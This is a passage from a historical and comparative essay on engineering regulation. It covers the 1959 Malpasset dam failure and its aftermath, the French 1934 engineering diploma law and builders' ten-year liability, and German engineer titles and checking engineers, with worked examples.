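In 1952 the département made the Génie Rural, the state corps of rural engineers, responsible for monitoring the dam but did not specify what that involved. A Génie Rural engineer named Dargeou repeatedly asked the prefect to organise the monitoring. The département signed a contract for surveys of the dam's movements only in February 1956, almost two years after the reservoir began to fill, and appointed nobody to interpret them. Nobody had measured the dam's position before filling began, so the later surveys had no proper baseline.

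A survey in July 1959 found that the lower part of the left side had moved by up to 17 millimetres. The dam was also shifting towards the left bank, but nobody noticed this until after the disaster. The results took about four months to reach the Génie Rural, which forwarded them to the prefect and the département's council, who both filed them. Coyne's firm received its copy shortly before the dam broke. Unlike the engineers at Bouzey, who had given up their best measurements, the département paid for measurements at Malpasset, but nobody was responsible for interpreting them.

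Drought and a delay in buying land upstream kept the reservoir from filling completely for five years. In November 1959 exceptional rain filled it quickly, and the guard, André Ferro, reported water seeping through the right bank. On 30 November the Génie Rural asked to open the valve at the bottom of the dam. The Ponts et Chaussées refused because the water would have damaged the site of a motorway bridge under construction downstream.

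The water passed its planned level on the morning of 2 December. The engineers of both corps met at the dam that afternoon and agreed to open the valve, which they did at about six o'clock. The dam burst at 9.14 that evening.

Duffaut and Larouzée attribute part of the delay to prestige. The Ponts et Chaussées ranked far above the Génie Rural, so its opinion carried more weight even at a dam for which the Génie Rural was responsible. The corps structure gave junior engineers a trained superior, but it also made it hard for a lower-ranking service to insist on a precaution.

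Opening the valve on 30 November would have kept the water lower, but nobody can say whether that would have saved the dam. The valve could release 50 cubic metres a second, so in two days it could have let out at most about 8.6 million cubic metres from a reservoir that held 50 million. In the last 24 hours the river brought in up to 150 cubic metres a second.

### How the rock gave way

At Malpasset, the rock under the dam failed before the concrete did. Investigators found slabs of rock still stuck to the undersides of the broken blocks, so the break had run through the ground below. An unsuspected fault about a metre thick passed some 15 metres under the dam. On the left bank, the fault and the natural grain of the rock bounded a wedge directly beneath the wall.

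Pierre Habib, a specialist in rock mechanics, tested samples of this rock and found that it let through far less water when compressed. The engineers Jean Bellier and Marcel Mary used his result to explain the collapse. The thrust of the dam compressed the rock beneath it and cut its permeability to a tenth or less, creating an underground barrier. Water seeping in from the reservoir was trapped behind this barrier, so it pressed on the wedge with the full pressure of the reservoir and pushed it up along the fault. The left side of the arch lost its support and leaned on the concrete block at its end. That block slid 2 metres, and the arch burst.

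Uplift destroyed both dams, acting inside the masonry at Bouzey and in the rock at Malpasset. The rules of 1897 and 1923 therefore did not protect Malpasset.

### An organisational accident

Duffaut and Larouzée reinterpret the disaster using a theory that the British psychologist James Reason developed in the 1990s. Reason argued that large accidents rarely come from one person's mistake. An organisation has several defences, such as surveys, checks, maintenance and alarms, and each has weaknesses that often result from decisions made long before. He compared the defences to slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident happening when the holes line up.

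The two authors count 21 human failures at Malpasset. They call 16 of them induced, meaning that the people involved could have chosen differently, and the other five fortuitous. The induced failures include the choice of a geologist without dam experience, the unspent survey money, the lack of anyone to interpret the measurements, and the refusal to open the valve. The fortuitous ones include inflation, which strained the budget, and the rivalry between the two corps.

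The theory explains well how competent people built and ran a dangerous dam. The count of 21 failures is less convincing, because it depends on how events are divided up. The paper describes each failure as necessary for the disaster, but some clearly were not. Ferro's lack of a telephone, for example, could not have made the dam break. As the paper acknowledges, a telephone would not have helped him give the alarm either, because his house was among the first the flood destroyed. The paper was also written with hindsight, and its co-author Pierre Duffaut had a family connection to the case. His father headed the dams department at the ministry of public works and worked on the disaster from the following day.

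### What the courts decided

Three panels with 18 experts in all studied the Malpasset collapse. The ministries appointed the first, mostly from their own senior engineers. The court in Draguignan appointed six academics, who concluded that the Génie Rural bore the whole responsibility. They pointed out that engineers had known about uplift since Bouzey, and criticised the lack of ground tests and of checks during the first filling. Coyne had accepted sole responsibility before he died in July 1960.

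The defence lawyers asked for another opinion. The third panel agreed that water under the dam had caused the failure, but said that nobody knew about the effect of pressure on this kind of rock when Coyne designed the dam. It added that the standards of the time did not require ground tests.

This disagreement depended on what an ordinary test would have revealed. After the disaster the state electricity company, EDF, measured how much the rock at Malpasset gave under load and ran the same tests at seven other dam sites. The Malpasset rock was the weakest, and many of the others were ten times stiffer. But dam engineers had not used such tests on ordinary foundations before, so an engineer who got the same reading in 1952 would have had little to compare it with. The courts sided with the defence. In 1967 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, let stand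 the finding that nobody had committed a fault at any stage.

Duffaut and Larouzée say they do not dispute the judgment, but remark that it merely shows that incompetence is not a crime. Under the third panel's reasoning, engineers who had followed official standards had a defence, even where the standards did not cover the rock. This was much the role for standards that Mesnager had suspected in 1928.

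A licence would not have kept Coyne from working on Malpasset, since any licensing board would have granted him one. His reputation was part of the problem, because it discouraged Corroy and others from questioning him. A separate licence for geologists who advise on dams might have excluded Corroy, but a general licence in geology would not have.

### What the state changed

After Malpasset the state again changed its rules and methods. Duffaut and Larouzée write that governments in many countries introduced new rules on dams and that rock mechanics became a discipline in its own right. Pierre Londe, an engineer in Coyne's firm, worked out a method for checking whether a block of rock under a dam could slide. He and Habib started four doctoral projects on water and stress in rock.

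The state also began to employ specialists to check dams. A training volume from ENGREF, the school for the state's rural and forestry engineers, has separate chapters on dam control at the ministry of industry and at the ministry of the environment. The ministry of industry had a technical office for large dams. An engineer at such an office works for a different ministry from the one that needs the water, unlike at Bouzey in 1884.

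France introduced new dam regulations from 2007. *Dams, the French Expertise* (2022), by CFBR, the national committee of dam engineers and owners, reports that the regulations class about 2,000 dams as important to public safety. The committee helped the government draw up the rules, so it is not a neutral source on them.

The present dam at Bouzey, a rockfill embankment from 1939, comes under the same system. An order of 29 May 2009 put it in class B, and a hazard study was due by the end of 2010, according to notes from a 2009 meeting of state dam engineers (Club Barrages Réservoirs, 2009).

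## Private engineers in France, the 1934 diploma law and builders' liability

André Coyne designed Malpasset as a private consultant, but he had trained in the state's schools and served in its corps. Most private engineers in France came by another route. At the start of the nineteenth century, only the state's own engineers, a few hundred men, had a recognised claim to the title of engineer. In 1829 four founders opened the École Centrale des Arts et Manufactures in Paris to train engineers for private industry. The sociologist Grelon calls this a hold-up on the title in *L'identité d'ingénieur chahutée par les évolutions du capitalisme* (Atlan and Grelon, 2009), a pair of talks by Grelon and a steel company manager.

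### The École Centrale and its imitators

Alphonse Lavallée, a businessman from Nantes, put his fortune into the school, and three scientists became its first professors. The prospectus promised to train doctors for factories and mills. Students took three years of courses, passed examinations, presented written work and left with a *diplôme d'ingénieur*. According to Grelon, nobody had used that term before.

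Centrale's founders wanted, as Le Bot and Michel put it, to get past the state's monopoly on trained engineers, and they used the diploma to do so. *Le diplôme d'ingénieur* (Godelier, 2020) explains that the École Polytechnique showed little interest in diplomas at first because its graduates mostly went into the army or the state corps and, unlike Centrale's, did not need to prove themselves to an employer. Centrale picked its students by informal interview, much as Perronet had done, until the state took it over in 1857 and introduced a written competition.

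The old corps had watched the pupils of Perronet's school on building sites for years before appointing them, whereas Centrale gave diplomas to people who had never held a job. Its graduates took several decades to persuade industry that the diploma was worth having. In the meantime, most engineers in private firms either came from the state corps or had no diploma.

Other schools copied the idea. The Arts et Métiers schools, which Napoleon had founded to train skilled workers, began training men who could pass as engineers. From the 1880s electricity created work that required specialised training. The universities, short of students, set up technical institutes and soon turned them into engineering schools. In 1891 Léon Eyrolles founded the École spéciale des travaux publics for the building trade. Godelier writes that its students based their claim to be engineers on their opposition to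 the engineers of the Ponts et Chaussées, who usually held the top jobs in building firms and placed the public orders for building work.

By 1934 about 60,000 people worked as engineers in France, far more than the state corps had ever employed. Many of the new engineering schools were small, specialised and known only in their own region. The older schools looked down on them, and the two sides kept arguing over who counted as an engineer.

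### The campaign for a law

According to Grelon's *La reconnaissance des ingénieurs autodidactes par la loi* (2025), half of those 60,000 people had no engineer's title, although their employers gave them engineers' responsibilities.

Engineers' unions, most of them founded just after the First World War, had long asked for a law to protect the title of engineer, and the engineering schools' alumni associations joined them. They complained of unfair competition from businesses that sold diplomas after a few months of study, and the slump made the complaint more urgent. Both groups had an interest in making their own diplomas scarcer, but the complaint was reasonable, since employers could not easily tell whether a diploma had taken three years or three months to earn.

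Parliament passed the law unanimously, but it turned out to be less exclusive than some of its supporters had hoped. The first official list included 90 schools, which many engineers thought was too many.

### What the law of 10 July 1934 protects

The law protects the full phrase "ingénieur diplômé". Its first article, printed in the Ministère de l'Éducation nationale's *Loi sur les conditions de délivrance et usage du titre d'ingénieur diplomé* (1934), requires anyone who uses the phrase to add the name of a recognised engineering title immediately after it. The full title therefore shows which school the engineer graduated from.

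The law created the Commission des titres d'ingénieur (CTI) to decide which private schools could award such titles. The minister chose half of its members from state higher education and the technical grandes écoles. The main employers' federation named a quarter, and engineers' associations and unions named the rest. The commission could rule on a private school only after an inspector had reported on its courses. The school could read the report, ask for a hearing, and appeal within two months. To withdraw a school's right to award diplomas, the authorities had to warn it, wait a year and inspect it again, and the commission had to protect students already enrolled.

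Under the 1934 law, state schools did not have to apply for recognition. The law also recognised, without any inquiry, private schools whose courses state engineers were attending at the time, treating the state's choice of a school for its own engineers as proof of the school's quality.

None of the 1934 law's seventeen articles forbids anyone to design a factory or a bridge. Parliament has since moved the rules into the Code de l'éducation, and the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur's *Arrêté du 18 janvier 2019 fixant la liste des Ecoles accréditées* (2019) cites articles L. 642-1 to L. 642-12 as its basis. The government has told the Assemblée nationale that the protected title now stands for five years of study after the baccalauréat. Falsely claiming the title is an offence under article 433-17 of the Penal Code, punishable by up to a year in prison and a fine of 15,000 euros (Ordre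 des architectes, 2024).

Anyone may still call themselves an "ingénieur", without further qualification. Daniel Atlan, the steel manager, trained as a scientist. When he asked a friend at a steelworks for a job, the friend told him that he was not an engineer and would never work in steel. In 1988 the steelmaker Usinor hired him under a contract that described him as a senior chief engineer. The 1934 law had no bearing on either the refusal or the hiring.

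### An examination for the self-taught

Article 8 of the law allowed self-taught technicians with five years' practice in industry to earn an engineering diploma by examination at the Conservatoire national des arts et métiers, a state institution in Paris that had taught evening classes for working people since the Revolution. The Conservatoire held the examination once a year from 1936. Candidates wrote a detailed account of their work as engineers and defended it before a jury. They also sat a written paper on theory, took oral examinations and carried out experiments in the Conservatoire's laboratories.

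Grelon explains article 8 by the fact that half of the country's working engineers had no title, and a law that ignored them would have insulted people whom industry depended on. SIDPE, the association of engineers who qualified through article 8, attributes it instead to a shortage of engineers, because so many graduates had died in the war of 1914–18. This is less convincing, since engineers in 1934 were afraid of unemployment.

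The examination still exists. According to Clermont Auvergne INP's *Guide IDPE 2025* (2024), candidates need at least five years in work that firms commonly give to engineers. The examination is the part of the French system closest to an American licence, because a jury judges each candidate on work already done, but it is voluntary and leads only to the title. SIDPE counts a little over 4,000 successful candidates since 1934, or about 45 a year.

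### How the commission judges a school

Schools today submit a file to the commission and receive a visit. According to France compétences (2020), the public body that oversees vocational qualifications, the procedure usually takes about six months and accreditation lasts at most six years. A school pays 9 euros for each diploma it awards, plus the costs of the audit.

In 2025 the commission examined a small engineering school at the University of Toulouse that teaches civil engineering, robotics and telecommunications. The school had about 250 students and awarded 75 diplomas in 2024. The five-person audit team, which included a foreign expert and a student, read the file, visited the school and met panels of staff, students and outside partners (Losson, Cordary and colleagues, 2025, *Rapport de mission d'audit*). They found that the school had completed five of the 16 recommendations the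 commission had made the year before and had started on the other eleven.

The auditors worried most about staffing. About 180 people taught at the school, some sixty of them part-timers from business and other outside employers, and the auditors found them competent and committed. But since its creation in 2011 the school had never had a teacher of its own, because all of them belonged to other departments of the university, which could in principle reassign them.

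In December 2025 the commission renewed the accreditation for three years instead of six. CTI's *Avis n° 2025/12 relatif à l'accréditation de Université de Toulouse* (2025) also required a detailed plan for formally assigning teachers to the school by 15 April 2026. Its other recommendations covered recruitment through a national competition, course descriptions in English, foreign exchanges and the response rate to graduate employment surveys. Only one singled out civil engineering, together with telecommunications, and it called for tests tied more closely to the skills the school meant to teach.

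The commission can therefore put real pressure on a school. It checks whether the school is likely to keep producing good graduates, but it does not examine the graduates or deal with them after they leave.

### Why engineers have no order

Every practising doctor and architect in France must join their profession's order, which keeps the register, sets rules of conduct and can strike members off. The Vichy government set up the architects' order at the end of 1940 and the doctors' soon afterwards. Didier counts nine of the present orders as founded or reorganised between 1941 and 1947. Nurses, physiotherapists and chiropodists got their orders in 2006.

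An order of engineers would have served the purposes of the 1934 campaign better than a protected title. It could have kept untrained people out of consulting work, answering the deputy Dominique Paillé's complaint, and disciplined careless engineers even if they had excellent diplomas. Because France has no such order, the only French authority available to sign the *Arrangement en vue de la reconnaissance mutuelle des qualifications professionnelles des ingénieurs* with the Ordre des ingénieurs du Québec was the CTI, which is responsible for schools rather than individual engineers.

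The objections to a compulsory order were practical. In 1934, one that admitted only graduates would have put half the country's engineers out of work or made their work illegal. Most engineers were also employees. A steel company can judge a metallurgist's competence, as a patient cannot judge a doctor's, and it bears the loss if he makes a mistake. Membership would also have been hard to define. According to a 2008 survey that Grelon cites, there were 662,800 graduate engineers under 65, of whom 365,000 did technical work at managerial level. Many of the others worked in finance, sales or administration, where it is not obvious what an order would have supervised.

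Engineers did not press for an order as a united group either. Grelon thinks they feel more loyal to their school than to their profession. Le Bot and Michel add that engineers won their title just as employers were starting to group them with other managers as *cadres*, a category that got its own union confederation in 1944. From then on they could defend their pay and status as cadres, without an order.

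The architects' order (Ordre des architectes), however, matters a good deal to engineers who work on buildings. Its Hauts-de-France council, in the order's *Bulletin d'informations juridiques* (2024), describes architecture as a regulated profession whose title the law of 3 January 1977 strictly protects. The law also requires most building permit applicants to have an architect draw up the design. France therefore reserves part of the work on a block of flats for licensed people, but the engineer who calculates its foundations does not need a licence.

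### Ten years of liability

The Civil Code provides the public's main protection against private engineers' mistakes. In its original 1804 version, article 1792 made architects and contractors liable for ten years if a building perished because of a defect in its construction or in the ground beneath it.

A law of 4 January 1978, usually called the Spinetta law after the chairman of the committee that prepared it, widened this liability. Article 1792 now covers every builder who has a contract with the owner, including engineers, and a developer who sells a finished building counts as a builder too. For ten years after the owner formally accepts the work, they are liable for damage that threatens the building's solidity or makes it unfit for use. The owner does not have to prove fault. A builder escapes liability only by proving that the damage had an outside cause, and no contract can exclude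 it.

Article 1792 still covers defects in the ground. The courts cleared the Malpasset defendants because they found that nobody had committed a fault, but the absence of fault is not a sufficient defence for a builder sued by an owner under article 1792.

The 1978 law also made two kinds of insurance compulsory, because a right to compensation is worth little if the contractor is bankrupt. Builders must insure their ten-year liability. Before work starts, the person who commissions the building must take out a separate policy called *dommages-ouvrage* (damage to the works), which pays for repairs before anyone determines who is at fault.

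### A crack in the sixth year

Suppose a developer builds thirty flats on clay soil, accepts the finished block in June 2020 and sells the flats. In the autumn of 2025, after a dry summer, a wide crack opens across a load-bearing wall and rain comes in. The foundations are too shallow for ground that shrinks as it dries.

Before work started, an architect registered with the architects' order drew up the design, and the town hall checked it against planning rules but did not check the structural calculations. An engineering firm did the calculations after a soil specialist had reported on the ground, and neither needed a licence or a diploma.

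The developer also hired a *contrôleur technique*, a technical inspector from a government-approved firm such as Bureau Veritas or Socotec. The inspector read the drawings and calculations, visited the site and gave the developer written opinions on the solidity of the building and the safety of the people in it. Inspection is compulsory for high-rise blocks, all but the smaller buildings open to the public, some very large structures and certain buildings in earthquake zones. An ordinary five-storey block is usually exempt, but insurers commonly require an inspector before they will cover the building.

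When the crack appears, the flat owners' association reports it to the dommages-ouvrage insurer. The insurer sends an expert and has 60 days to say whether it accepts the claim and 90 days to make an offer. If the repairs cost 600,000 euros, it pays the full amount, and the association can strengthen the foundations without suing anyone.

The insurer then recovers the money from the builders' insurers. If the experts put 60 per cent of the blame on the soil specialist, 30 per cent on the engineering firm and 10 per cent on the inspector, their insurers pay 360,000, 180,000 and 60,000 euros respectively. An agreement among insurers lets them settle most such cases with a single expert. A subcontractor has no contract with the developer and so is not liable under article 1792, but whoever hired it can claim against it.

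Hairline cracks that let in no water and weaken nothing would not qualify. In the eleventh year the owners would pay for everything themselves. If the developer had illegally bought no policy, the owners could still sue the developer and the builders, but they would have to sue before June 2030 and might wait years for the money.

### Judging the engineer or judging the work

A French engineer usually receives the diploma at about 23. No authority is obliged to check the engineer's competence after that, so someone who stops learning at 30 keeps the title until retirement. The national engineers' federation, Ingénieurs et scientifiques de France, acknowledges this weakness in its *Manuel de l'ingénieur* (2021). It tells graduates that they will soon discover the limits of what they know, because what school really taught them was how to learn.

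The French reply is that inspectors and courts judge the building, so it matters less how well its designer once did as a student. This argument is strong for flats, because the inspector reviews the designer's calculations, which a licensing board never does. The law also bars inspectors from designing or building anything, or acting as experts in disputes, so they do not review their own firm's work. The corps had no such separation between design and review at Bouzey. An American licence does not fully meet the objection either, since boards rarely examine engineers again after the second examination.

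Insurance also provides a rough check on competence. Insurers ask about a firm's qualifications and past claims, and they charge more or refuse cover if they dislike the answers. Because cover is compulsory for building work, it resembles a licence that private companies issue and renew each year. But it is a weak licence, because a builder whom insurers turn down can ask a public body, the Bureau central de tarification, to set a price at which an insurer must provide cover.

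The reply has two larger gaps. First, liability mostly provides money after the damage is done, so it compensates the owners of a cracked wall much better than the family of someone killed by a falling one. Second, the inspector is supposed to prevent such accidents but can only advise, not stop the work, and the developer pays the inspector. French boiler owners in the 1880s similarly chose and paid their inspectors.

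The other gap is that these rules cover only construction, and the insurance duty is narrower still. The Code des assurances exempts the state when it builds for itself, and it excludes most road, rail, port and river works. A private engineer who designs a chemical reactor or a machine tool is subject to different safety rules, which apply to the plant or the product. The protected diploma gives the same assurance about engineers in those fields as in construction, but there is no general ten-year guarantee or compulsory building insurance.

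## Engineers in German industry, the protected title and the checking engineer

French law protects an engineering diploma but lets anyone use the word "ingénieur". Around 1900 a group of German academic engineers tried and failed to reserve the word "Ingenieur" for themselves. The German states protected it in the 1970s, but for a much larger group. The states also supervise private building work more closely than France does, because a building authority can have a second engineer check the structural calculations.

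### Public service and the workshop

German engineers came from the public service and from the craft trades, as the historian Wolfgang König (2016) explains in *Education and Social Standing*. State engineers built roads, canals and harbours, and from the eighteenth century some of them trained in technical schools on the French model. Industry had no such schools. Mechanical engineers started as craft workers, and firms promoted them from the workshop floor.

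In the 1820s and 1830s, German state officials decided that workshops alone would not produce enough engineers to catch up with Britain. Every large and medium-sized state founded a technical school, which at first taught at about the level of a trade school. Most of today's technical universities date from those two decades.

König reports that, with a few exceptions, historians now think these schools did little for industrialisation. The main evidence is that most graduates went into public service, while firms kept recruiting from their own workers. A Prussian who had studied could take the state examinations and hope for a permanent post with a rank and a title, which few machine shops could match.

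This evidence may understate the schools' contribution to industry because it counts graduates by employer. An engineer who built railways for the state counts as an official, even though factories depended on those railways. König himself says that nobody can measure exactly how much education contributed to German industry.

Firms began to hire graduates in large numbers after the founding of the German Empire in 1871. Engineers who had learned only in the workshop dominated until the 1880s, then their share fell quickly. By the First World War, Germany had more than 100,000 engineers.

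### The technical colleges and university rank

The schools had by then become Technische Hochschulen, but they ranked below the universities, which trained the country's lawyers, doctors and clergy. McClelland (1982), in *Professionalization and Higher Education in Germany*, traces the gap to the early nineteenth century, when the universities became almost wholly theoretical and rejected practical training. They prized *Bildung*, the formation of a person through free study. Governments accepted the distinction and set up separate schools for technical subjects, often under a ministry of commerce. Early engineering schools drilled their pupils and gave them little of the freedom university students had.

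Engineers felt slighted by this. They compared themselves above all with lawyers, who held most of the leading posts in the public service. The right to confer doctorates became the main symbol of the dispute, because only universities had it. The technical colleges won it around 1900, about when their Diplom-Ingenieur degree became the normal qualification for academically trained engineers. By 1906 Prussia accepted the degree in place of its own first state examination. The colleges gained full formal equality with the universities around 1920, although they remained separate institutions until the 1960s.

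To gain this rank, they accepted a more theoretical education. The colleges modelled engineering on physics and mathematics, and König finds that German colleges did this earlier and went further than those elsewhere. Professors fought over whether to teach more practice or more theory, and industrialists complained that the graduates did not suit their firms.

Industrialists, cities and private founders responded by opening intermediate technical schools, which taught engineering at a more practical level than the colleges. The states later opened more. Before the First World War these schools produced about five engineers for every one from a Technische Hochschule. Their successors are today's universities of applied sciences, and the ratio is now about one to one.

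The United States had no comparable middle level. According to *Engineering a Link Between Universities and Vocational Schools*, a comparison of the two countries between 1860 and 1925, American engineering colleges multiplied more than those of any other country, but the country neglected the training of technicians and foremen. Some Americans associated vocational schools with dropouts and the reform of criminals. In Germany, large companies gave industrialists and practical engineers more influence over technical education, which they used in the argument over who was an engineer.

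### Why the word "engineer" stayed open

After 1900 the engineering associations argued about who counted as an engineer. Graduates of the technical colleges, graduates of the intermediate schools and people trained in the workshop all called themselves engineers. An influential group of academic engineers wanted to reserve the name for college graduates and call the intermediate schools' graduates technicians.

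At a ratio of five to one, that proposal would have taken the title from five of every six school-trained engineers. Industrialists and managers opposed it because they valued practical experience and results, and did not want to lower the standing of people their firms relied on. They may also have welcomed a large supply of engineers who could not claim a college graduate's salary, though König does not say so.

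The academics could not count on the largest association either. The Verein Deutscher Ingenieure (VDI), founded in 1856 or 1857, took in engineers, industrialists and laymen interested in technology. College graduates were only a minority of its members, and most supporters of the intermediate schools belonged to it. From the 1880s many members left for groups that promoted their interests more strongly. Academic engineers had their own association, the Verband Deutscher Diplom-Ingenieure. *Tagung 1926*, published in its journal Technik und Kultur (1926), announced a conference despite what it called great hardship in the technical occupations.

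In McClelland's account, engineers wanted the state to keep mere mechanics and tinkerers from using the title. That demand is more modest than the one König describes, and closer to the French complaint of the 1930s about diplomas sold after a few months of study. The two demands could easily have existed together, since an intermediate school graduate had as much reason as a professor to object to tinkerers, but neither succeeded.

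American employers took a similar position on state licensing a little later. In both countries, the firms that employed most engineers wanted to judge them for themselves.

### Whether these engineers formed a profession

The standard sociology of professions drew its examples largely from Britain and the United States, where members of an occupation organised themselves and won the right to set their own standards with relatively little state interference. McClelland argues that a theory built on these conditions cannot apply to a society as bureaucratic and authoritarian as imperial Germany.

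In 1860 most members of Germany's established professions worked for the state or a church, including all clergymen and professors and a large proportion of law graduates. McClelland argues that an occupation's prestige rose with its closeness to public authority. His best example is private attorneys, who complained that they had lost status after a national law of 1878 loosened their ties to the state, even though they needed the same qualifications as judges. On the Anglo-American model, looser ties to the state should have raised their standing.

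Attorneys are an imperfect example, because their number also rose after 1878 and their average income seems to have fallen, so some may have objected only to the loss of income. But other occupations also turned to the state for recognition. In 1896 the German chemists' association began to demand a state examination for chemists, although no government had asked for one. Most professional organisations accepted state control of training and certification, and asked only for better examiners and longer courses.

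Gispen (1988), in *German Engineers and American Social Theory*, starts from a similar doubt. The "professionalisation" of German engineers is less straightforward than it sounds, he writes, because in everyday German the word refers to the change from amateur to paid work. He adds that the first leaders of the profession in Britain and the United States were engineers who ran businesses and had learned from practice. He also cites Harry Lintsen's study of the Dutch civil engineering corps, which rejects the concept of a profession altogether.

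In the later article *Gemeinsamkeiten und Gegensätze*, Gispen (2006) also warns against making the contrast too neat. Historians describe a typical Anglo-American engineer who learned on the job, had little patience with theory, earned his standing through reputation and worked for private business. Gispen calls this a useful caricature. American engineering schools borrowed from France and then from Germany, and the gap between the two traditions began to narrow in the late nineteenth century. One lasting difference was that continental countries used educational certificates to separate engineers from technicians.

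McClelland's argument fits the Prussian building official very well. It fits the engineer in a machine factory less well because, by McClelland's own account, governments at first regarded the new occupations as trades and left them more freedom than lawyers or doctors had. Judging by König's evidence, employers decided the dispute over the title. The factory engineer had neither the self-government of the Anglo-American model nor the official rank that McClelland puts at the centre of the German model.

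### The engineering laws of the 1970s and the chambers

Until the 1970s a German could become an engineer without attending an engineering school. The states then passed engineering laws that required a degree from one. König sees these laws as the definite end of the workshop engineer.

The academic engineers of 1900 would not have seen this as a victory for them, since graduates of both kinds of school could use the title. The laws also came so late that they placed little burden on industry. By then, workshop engineers had long been a very small minority, unlike the untitled engineers of France in 1934.

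The engineering laws protect the title of engineer, but they do not stop a firm from putting a gifted mechanic in charge of designing gearboxes, as long as it does not call the mechanic an engineer. The rules for construction are stricter, because the states reserve certain tasks for qualified people.

State law also provides for chambers of engineers, which are closer to an order of engineers than anything in France. According to Ingenieurkammer Sachsen's *Vertreterwahl 2026* (2026), Saxony's chamber has an assembly of 27 unpaid representatives who serve four-year terms. They decide the matters that the state engineering law assigns to the chamber, pass its statutes and set up its committees.

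The chamber's members are either consulting engineers, who hold 18 of the 27 seats, or voluntary members. Engineers employed by a factory can join as voluntary members but are not required to. The chamber therefore mainly represents engineers who sell advice to clients, which largely avoids the French objection that an order would consist mostly of employees.

### Who the checking engineers are

The German states do grant what amounts to a licence to practise for one kind of work, checking another engineer's structural calculations for the building authority. A private engineer needs state recognition as a *Prüfingenieur*, or checking engineer, to do this. The American licence instead covers making the design.

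The arrangement took shape in Prussia between the world wars. The Prussian state archive, the Geheimes Staatsarchiv, holds a finance ministry file from 1910 to 1928 on the introduction of statistics on accidents in reinforced-concrete buildings (*Einführung einer Statistik über die Unfälle bei Eisenbetonbauten*). Reinforced concrete was still fairly new, and once it has set nobody can see whether the steel bars inside are in the right place. By 1932 Berlin had a state office for checking structural calculations, the subject of *Staatliche Prüfungsstelle für statische Berechnungen in Berlin* (1932). A committee on checking engineers met between 1939 and 1942, and its records survive as *Ausschuß für Prüfingenieure für Statik. Sitzungen*. The dates suggest, but do not prove, that concrete accidents helped bring about the arrangement.

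The requirements for becoming a checking engineer today are much higher than those for an American licence. Land Berlin requires a civil engineering degree and at least ten years of full-time experience in structural calculation, site management or similar work. Candidates must have spent at least five of those years preparing calculations for unusually difficult structures of many different kinds, and they also need at least a year in site management. In Bavaria, candidates must show their theoretical knowledge to a state commission, according to *Vier-Augen-Prinzip erhöht die Sicherheit am Bau* (2021) by Markus Hennecke, vice-president of the checking engineers' federal association.

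Lower Saxony's ministry publishes a list of its recognised checking engineers for the local building authorities, most recently in *Bauaufsicht; anerkannte Prüfingenieure für Baustatik im Land Niedersachsen* (2026). The list also includes a checking office that belongs to the city of Hanover. A German authority can therefore have its own employees check a design or send it to a state-approved private engineer.

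Bavaria's building ordinance, the *PrüfVBau*, provides for two kinds of checker. The building authority commissions a *Prüfingenieur*, or checking engineer, who works under the supervision of the state building ministry. The client, or whoever else is responsible under building law, commissions a *Prüfsachverständiger*, or checking expert, who certifies that the design meets the building rules. The second arrangement resembles French technical inspection. Both checkers have the same general duties, including impartiality.

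Unlike French technical inspectors, German checkers also work as designers, which Hennecke regards as a strength of the system because it keeps them in touch with practice. It could also make them reluctant to offend one another, since an engineer who checks a rival's bridge may later have to submit a bridge to that rival. Under the Bavarian ordinance, an independent checker must not have or represent any interest in producing, trading or supplying goods connected with the work. This rules out somebody who sells steel beams, but it does less to prevent bias from rivalry or friendship between designers.

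The states therefore supervise the checkers. Baden-Württemberg set up an office for this in 1956, with tasks taken largely from a 1942 regulation. According to the Landesstelle für Bautechnik's own history, *Wir über uns*, the office advised building authorities on difficult structures, assessed building accidents, and rechecked some of the checkers' work. In Hesse, checkers must keep a register of their jobs on an official form. The authority uses the data to see whether they carry out their duties properly, according to an instruction from the Regierungspräsidium Darmstadt (2025).

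### A roof calculated twice

Take a school sports hall with a flat timber roof, built against a taller classroom block. Glued laminated timber beams cross the hall every 5 metres. Each is 16 metres long, 180 millimetres wide and 900 millimetres deep.

The designer assumes that the roof weighs 0.8 kilonewtons per square metre, about the weight of 80 kilograms, and that snow adds another 0.8. The design rules increase both figures for safety, the roof's own weight by a factor of 1.35 and the snow by 1.5:

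1.35 × 0.8 + 1.5 × 0.8 = 2.28 kilonewtons per square metre

Each beam carries a strip of roof 5 metres wide, so the load q is 11.4 kilonewtons per metre of beam. A beam resting on two supports bends most in the middle, where the bending moment M is qL²/8 for a length L. For this 16-metre beam, M is 11.4 × 16² / 8, or 365 kilonewton-metres. The greatest stress in a rectangular beam of width b and depth h is 6M/bh², which is 15.0 newtons per square millimetre here. The limit for this grade of timber under snow is 16.6, so the beam passes.

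The checking engineer starts again from the architect's drawings and notices the taller building. Wind will pile snow up against its wall, and the checker doubles the snow load on the beams nearest to it. The arithmetic is the same as before, but the result is very different:

| | Designer | Checker | Corrected beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow load (kN/m²) | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Beam depth (mm) | 900 | 900 | 1,080 |
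| Bending moment (kNm) | 365 | 557 | 557 |
| Stress (N/mm²) | 15.0 | 22.9 | 15.9 |
| Permitted stress (N/mm²) | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 |

The stress in the original beam is more than a third too high. The beam might still have stood for years, because without the safety factors the drifted snow produces a stress of 15.8, and good timber of this grade breaks at 24 or more. But the mistake would have used up, without anyone in the hall noticing, most of the reserve that protects the building against a knot in the wood, a leaking roof or an exceptional winter.

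The checker writes a report rather than redesigning the roof. On the LBV Brandenburg's model form, *Muster Prüfbericht Standsicherheit*, the checker can certify that the documents are correct, subject to the corrections marked on them and a numbered list of conditions. Here, one condition would require deeper beams beside the wall. The checker can leave some documents, such as the workshop drawings, for a later report. The checker completes the check only after examining the stability calculations, the fire resistance of the load-bearing parts and the construction drawings.

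According to Rhineland-Palatinate's finance ministry, checking engineers there also supervise construction if the building authority commissions them to. They then check whether the builders have installed the deeper beams. The authority relies on the checking engineer's certificate when it allows people to use the building.

A second calculation catches slips and oversights, but it is less useful when both engineers have learned the same wrong theory, as probably happened at Bouzey. German checking engineers work from the same technical standards as the engineers whose calculations they check.

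### What is known about the results

Hennecke admits that builders often see the checkers as a nuisance, and suggests that this is because their contribution to the finished building looks small from outside. An article in the checkers' journal, Der Prüfingenieur, points out that a slow check can also delay a building, so that the client pays more interest or loses rent and may try to recover the loss from the checker. Checkers who approve a faulty design have at least contributed to the damage, and can face claims for that too. The article treats the client's financial losses separately from harm to neighbours, visitors and other outsiders.

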